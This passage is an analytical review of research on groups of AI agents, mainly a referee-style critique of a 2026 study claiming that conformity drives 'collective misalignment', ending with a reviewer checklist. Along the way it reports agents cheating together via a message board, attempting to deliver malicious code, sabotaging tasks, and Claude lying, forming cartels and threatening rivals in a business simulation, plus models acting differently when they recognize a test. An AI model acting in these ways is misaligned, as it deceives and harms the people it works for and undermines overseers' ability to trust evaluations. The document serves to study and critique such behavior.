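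It is also unclear how much the agents in the Hugging Face attack led one another to misbehave. Some reasoned that they should continue because others were doing so. But an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents on the board could have behaved alike because only those inclined to cheat had found it. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and used models with weakened refusals, so the incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary deployed agents would behave this way.

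More evidence supports a weaker prediction, which is that people can't infer how a group will behave by testing its members separately. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents each held some of the facts needed to choose between two options. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36% of the time, over 400 episodes per model.

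### From one generation to the next

Early results suggested that language models were generally cooperative. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study by Fontana and co-authors in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas and cooperated at least as much as a typical person. Newer models have shown no consistent trend.

| Behavior | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
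| Cooperation in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: 50.3% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| The same, Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |
| Attempted delivery of malicious code in AISI's scenarios, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7% | GPT-6 Astra: 32% |
| The same, Anthropic | Mythos 5: 60% | Mythos 5.1: 0.3% |

The first two rows reverse the ranking that Payne and Alloui-Cros found, so that ranking would have wrongly predicted that OpenAI's next small model would be more trusting than Google's. Their description of Gemini as calculating was a better guide to Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated more often but stopped as soon as nobody could retaliate.

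The table shows that defection rose from about 50% of moves with GPT-4o mini to about 94% with GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company switching from the first model to the second would get one that defects 33 times as often. The 33-fold figure is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o mini to the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Model size may explain part of that fall, because the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

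Some results were more stable. Four of Anthropic's larger models each cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time in Affonso's game. In the experiment with incompatible tasks, every generation began with sabotage, although later ones were better at ending it. Evidence that a kind of failure can occur has therefore held up better than estimates of how often it does.

Changes in training can make a result obsolete quickly. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition after Anthropic had trained it on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared. Before applying such a result to a deployed agent, a reviewer should therefore ask for new runs with that agent's model version, prompt and tools.

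## A complete review of one study: conformity and misalignment among AI agents

Giordano De Marzo, a computational social scientist at the University of Konstanz, studies groups of language models with equations that physicists developed for magnets. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated how opinions on 100 topics spread among copies of nine models. They conclude that "individually aligned" agents can settle into stable misaligned states as a group, and that a few adversarial agents can sometimes push them there. If this applies to deployed systems, testing agents one at a time isn't enough to show that they will stay aligned as a group.

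### How the simulation works

Each group has 50 agents that run on the same model. Every agent holds one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step the program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of the other 49 agents and the opinion each one supports. The agent must reply with the opinion it wants to support. It has no memory of earlier steps, doesn't see its own current opinion, and doesn't exchange arguments with other agents.

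The replies depend on how the group is divided. Let *m* be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that *m* runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues fitted this curve for each model and topic:

Chance of choosing A = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β (beta) measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their built-in bias toward A. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) independently found that models of opinion change fit language models much better when they include a built-in bias than when they use averaging alone.

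Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. An agent facing an evenly divided group chooses A 60% of the time. If all the others support B, it chooses A less than 3% of the time.

A large group stops changing on average when *m* = tanh(β(*m* + *h*)). With these values, the equation has two stable solutions. A group that starts with more than about 40% support for A ends with nearly 99%, and one that starts below that ends with about 3.5%. The second group is stuck on B even though its members lean toward A. De Marzo and colleagues call this state metastable because it lasts a long time, but chance could eventually end it in a finite group.

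Two stable solutions exist only if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough. The largest bias that allows them is about 0.14 when β is 1.5, 0.27 when β is 2 and 0.43 when β is 3. By this test, more than 60% of the topics could trap groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The share is about 60% for Google's Gemini model and 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

De Marzo and colleagues also added "stubborn" agents that never change their opinion. In their main example, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents and pushed them from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". The group kept that position after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced no lasting change.

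### The claim at each strength

| Strength | Claim | Does the evidence reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A group of language models can stay on an opinion that its members lean against | Yes, with these models and this prompt |
| Mechanism | This happens because majority pull overcomes individual bias | Mostly |
| Tendency | Groups of language models are vulnerable on many topics, and more capable models are more vulnerable | Only the first half, and only in this setup |
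| Forecast | Attackers will be able to tip groups of deployed agents into lasting misalignment | No |

The possibility claim in the table leaves out the word "aligned" for two reasons. First, De Marzo and colleagues write that each agent behaves well when tested alone, but they report no such test. They infer the model's own bias from choices that agents made while looking at other agents' opinions. Second, they count a group as misaligned when it goes against that bias, whichever opinion the bias favors. Most of the topics are political disputes, and six are matters of taste such as cats versus dogs, so a group can go against the model's bias without departing from human values.

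Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) handled both problems better in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used a naming game like the earlier letter-choosing experiment and measured each model's preference before any interaction. They found that groups could amplify this preference, reverse it, or develop one where individuals had none. They also state that by "misalignment" they mean a mismatch between individuals and the group, not a departure from human values.

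Other experiments do support the general warning that a model can pass a test alone and fail it in a group. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) tested models on simple visual judgments, such as matching the lengths of lines. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, the models were right 100% of the time alone but began to give wrong answers after reading that others had given wrong answers. Vaid's cheating experiments also had a baseline of agents working alone.

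The renewable-energy result points to a limit the abstract omits, which is that models resist lasting change on topics where their bias is strong. Developers presumably try to give models strong biases against seriously harmful acts. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that every model tested conformed, but mostly toward answers close to its own. An attacker might get around this resistance by moving a group in small steps, but De Marzo and colleagues tested only a single jump between two fixed opinions.

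The mechanism claim has good mathematical support because the fitted curves predict when groups will tip. But "conformity" may not be the right name for the cause. Language models often repeat text that appears many times in a prompt, and an agent facing a large majority reads the same phrase dozens of times. De Marzo and colleagues tried five prompt wordings, but all of them included the list of agents. Testing a list of the same phrases with no mention of agents would help separate social influence from repetition.

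### The code and the prompt

De Marzo and colleagues have published their code, data and full prompts. They update agents one at a time, so the result does not depend on all agents updating at once, and they shuffle the names and the order of the list at every step. The S-shaped curve also remained when they changed the sampling temperature and the prompt's wording.

The paper's descriptions of the experiment contain small mismatches. The main text and the supplement quote what should be the same prompt, but the first has "AI agents" where the second has "AI assistants". The model labeled Gemini 2.5 Flash is actually the smaller Flash-Lite. Neither mismatch threatens the main result, but someone repeating the experiment would need to know the exact prompt and model.

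A more serious problem is that the published prompt includes an opinion only if another agent holds it. Once all the others support B, the prompt no longer includes A. To return to A, the agent would have to come up with that opinion without seeing it in the prompt, and state it in wording the program accepts. The program discards replies in any other wording and leaves the agent's opinion unchanged.

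This makes agents less likely to abandon a unanimous opinion than they would be if they could always see both options, so it could exaggerate how long a group keeps its changed opinion after the stubborn agents leave. It can't explain the whole result, because agents also follow large majorities when both opinions are on the list. But De Marzo and colleagues should have tested for this effect by naming both options in every prompt, which would have been easy.

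### How many independent observations?

When 50 copies of one model have no memories, each reply is another draw from the same response curve, so the copies are not 50 independent subjects. The natural unit is therefore the curve for one model on one topic. Nine models and 100 topics give at most 900 curves.

Those curves are also not fully independent. Three of the 100 topics concern abortion, three concern gun ownership, and two are nearly identical questions about the right to die. De Marzo and colleagues show in a supplementary analysis that the models' biases are mostly positively correlated too. For a claim about language models in general, the sample is nine models from four developers, and four of the nine are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. All nine date from 2025 or earlier.

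Another limit of the percentages of vulnerable topics is that De Marzo and colleagues chose the topics themselves. The 60% figure therefore applies to their list and not to the decisions that deployed agents make. It could be higher for a list with more matters of taste and lower for one with more settled moral questions.

The evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable is even weaker. De Marzo and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families. The larger model usually followed the majority more, but the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5. In the other two families, the larger model also had slightly stronger biases, which protect against lasting change.

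### Where the tipping points come from

De Marzo and colleagues both derived and measured their tipping points, which is more than most studies of this kind do. Let *z* be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and let *s* be 1 if the stubborn agents support A and −1 if they support B. If *m* now describes the whole group, including the stubborn agents, it settles where

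*m* = tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + *z*(*s* − *m*).

As *z* rises, one of the stable solutions eventually disappears, and the group has to move to the other. The table applies this equation to 50 ordinary agents that mostly support A. The values of β and *h* are illustrative.

| Majority pull (β) | Bias toward A (*h*) | Stubborn supporters of B needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 6 |
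| 3 | 0.1 | 22 |

Changing the bias by 0.1 moves the point at which an agent is undecided only from 50% support for A to 45%, but it changes the number of stubborn agents needed by roughly half. De Marzo and colleagues acknowledge that rewording the prompt can shift β and *h* enough to make a topic vulnerable or safe. Their figure of fewer than 10% adversarial agents applies only to some topics, and the 35 agents in their main example made up 41% of the enlarged group.

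The study measured the tipping points by slowly changing the number of stubborn agents in each group, then reversing the process. The results matched the equation well across the nine models. This is good evidence that the equation describes the simulation, but both sides of the comparison use the same models and prompt, so the match doesn't show that the equation describes anything else.

The sweeps may also have been too fast. After each change, the program ran 50 update steps before taking measurements. If each step updates one agent, as the paper describes, about 36% of the 50 agents would not have had a turn yet. Groups would then seem to tip later than they really do in both directions, which would make the gap between the two directions look too wide. The experiment in which the stubborn agents left does not have this problem.

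The effect of group size is uncertain. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, majority pull stayed level or rose as groups grew, while bias tended to fall. De Marzo and colleagues infer that larger groups may be more vulnerable. But *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), an earlier study with a similar design, found that majority pull usually weakened in larger groups. It estimated that agreement became unlikely above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The earlier study used different models and meaningless options, which may explain the conflict.

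Flint and colleagues studied another group-size threshold, above which every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. It ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. A company could not safely assume that any of these numbers applies to its own agents.

### Which features of deployed agents are missing?

| Present in the simulation | Missing from it |
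|---|---|
| Real language models make the choices | Step-by-step reasoning |
| Agents influence each other through text | Arguments and evidence |
| Copies of one model act together | Groups that mix different models |
| Agents act at different times | Memory, including an agent's own last opinion |
| Some agents never change their minds | Tools, tasks and consequences |
| | Limits on which agents hear from which |
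| | People or software that can step in |

Several features missing from the study would probably weaken conformity. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. The models switched to that answer in 13.3% of cases, but in only 6.7% when they reasoned step by step. De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off, or set it to the minimum, in every model where they could.

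The way agents learn about each other's opinions can also affect how often they conform. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations of groups of language models, repeated an earlier experiment on herd behavior. Models switched answers less often when they had to work out their peers' views from a discussion instead of reading a summary. The audit also found that leading models could identify the purpose of an experiment from its instructions about 65% of the time. Agents that recognize a conformity test may act differently during the test than they would at work.

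How the prompt describes the peers could raise or lower conformity. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, models conformed more when the prompt described everyone as AI assistants (17.4%) and much less when the peers belonged to an arbitrary rival group (4.2%). De Marzo and colleagues' prompts describe the peers as AI.

The evidence for lasting change looks weaker than the evidence for conformity. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), Magistrali and Shani report that agents with memories and a work task moved back, on average, toward their original behavior once the pressure ended.

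Other evidence supports the worry about deployed agents. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports that conformity also appears in simulated workflows where agents have roles and limited resources. In one of Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat in the team's record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%. This suggests that an officially approved example can change behavior without a majority. If so, a formula based on the size of the majority could underestimate the danger in some workplaces.

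The study meets only part of the transfer rule. Some agents that do real work influence one another, but nobody has shown that this locks them into a harmful state, and reasoning, memory or outside checks might prevent that. De Marzo was more cautious about the 2024 study, saying in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* that it showed "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents could already cooperate on complex tasks.

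### Would a safety factor help?

Some organizations will have to decide whether to deploy a group of agents before better evidence exists. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they estimate the failure rate in deployment by multiplying the rate in simulation by a safety factor. For example, a simulated failure rate of 2% and a factor of 5 would give an estimate of 10%. The paper recommends a small factor for a well-tested simulation of a restricted setting and a larger one for a complex setting.

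This has the merit of making people state how little they trust a simulation. But Reid and colleagues give no procedure for choosing the factor, and the arithmetic has other problems:

- Zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, it is better to multiply the upper limit of about 0.3%, which gives 1.5% with a factor of 5.
- A large rate can become impossible. Doubling the 60% of topics on which Gemini is vulnerable gives 120%. Multiplying the odds instead would turn 60% into 75%.
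- A factor above 1 assumes that the simulation is too optimistic. De Marzo and colleagues' simulation leaves out reasoning, which probably makes it too pessimistic in that respect.
- The simulated failure and the real one have to be the same kind of event. No factor can convert a change of opinion about nuclear power into a rate of sabotage.

A safety factor produces a cautious number for planning, but measuring the strength of evidence takes a likelihood ratio. Suppose De Marzo and colleagues' result had a 90% chance of occurring if groups of deployed agents can get locked into harmful behavior, and a 60% chance if they can't, because language models follow lists of opinions either way. The ratio would be 1.5, enough to raise someone's belief that such lock-in can happen from 20% to 27%. If the two chances were equal, the result would be no evidence for lock-in, but applying a safety factor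 to it would still produce an estimate that could look authoritative.

Safety factors are therefore most useful late in testing, when the simulation already resembles the real system and produces the failure being studied. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simple simulations to realistic isolated tests, then to a limited pilot, and finally to monitored deployment.

### A sample referee's verdict

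The study shows that copies of one language model can keep an opinion they lean against when each copy sees only a list of the others' opinions. The measured response curves and accurate predictions of tipping points are strong evidence that this can happen. The open code, shuffled lists, and tests of different prompts and group sizes are also strengths.

The title and abstract overstate the results. De Marzo and colleagues did not test whether the agents were aligned when acting alone, and they counted any departure from a model's own bias as misalignment. Their prompt omits an opinion once no other agent holds it, which may exaggerate how long agreement lasts. The shares of vulnerable topics come from a hand-picked list of topics and nine older models with little or no reasoning.

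I recommend major revision. The authors should test each agent alone, name both options in every prompt, and repeat the removal experiment. They should write about groups getting stuck on opinions, rather than "misalignment", unless the new results support that word. They should present attacks on deployed systems as a hypothesis.

Companies that run groups of agents should treat the study as a good reason to test those agents together, but they should not use its tipping points as safety limits.

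### Two experiments that could change the verdict

The first would fix the existing simulation. Researchers would ask each model for its answer when it is alone, then run the groups with both options in every prompt, with and without reasoning. The topics would include rules that developers clearly want models to follow, such as refusing to help with fraud. If agents that follow a rule when alone keep breaking it after the stubborn agents leave, the study's central claim will have the support it now lacks. If they return to following the rule as soon as both options are visible, the original prompt probably caused much of the lasting change.

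The second would test whether the finding transfers to groups of agents with memory and tools doing a real job, such as reviewing software changes. Some groups would mix models from different companies. In some groups, researchers would plant a few agents that approve unsafe changes, remove them, and keep watching for much longer than the planted agents were present. Other groups would have no planted agents. With 30 independent groups in each condition, finding no lasting change in any group that had planted agents would put the rate of lasting change below about 10% for that job. The forecast would be much more credible if most of those groups showed lasting change.

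### A checklist for other studies

*The claim*

1. Which agents do what, under which conditions, and what is supposed to follow about which real systems?
2. Is the claim a possibility, a mechanism, a tendency or a forecast?
3. Did the authors measure the important words in the title, such as "aligned" or "cooperative"?

*The program*

4. Can someone else rerun it with the same code, prompts, seeds and model versions?
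5. What does an agent see in the first round, or when all the others agree? What happens to an unclear reply?
6. Does the result survive a different update order, new wording and a much longer run?

*The runs*

7. What unit is the conclusion about, and how many independent ones did the authors observe?
8. Is the effect large enough to matter, whatever its p-value?

*The thresholds*

9. Did the authors measure the threshold, derive it, or do both?
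10. How far does it move with the model, the topic, the group size and the length of the run?

*The transfer*

11. What evidence shows that the same mechanism operates in the real system?
12. Which missing feature could cancel or reverse the result?
13. Has anyone seen the effect in agents doing real work?
14. How likely was this result if the claim about real systems is false?

If the answer to question 3 or 4 is "no", a reviewer has reason to ask for revisions before going further. A study needs good answers to questions 11 to 14 to support a forecast, but not to support a possibility claim.
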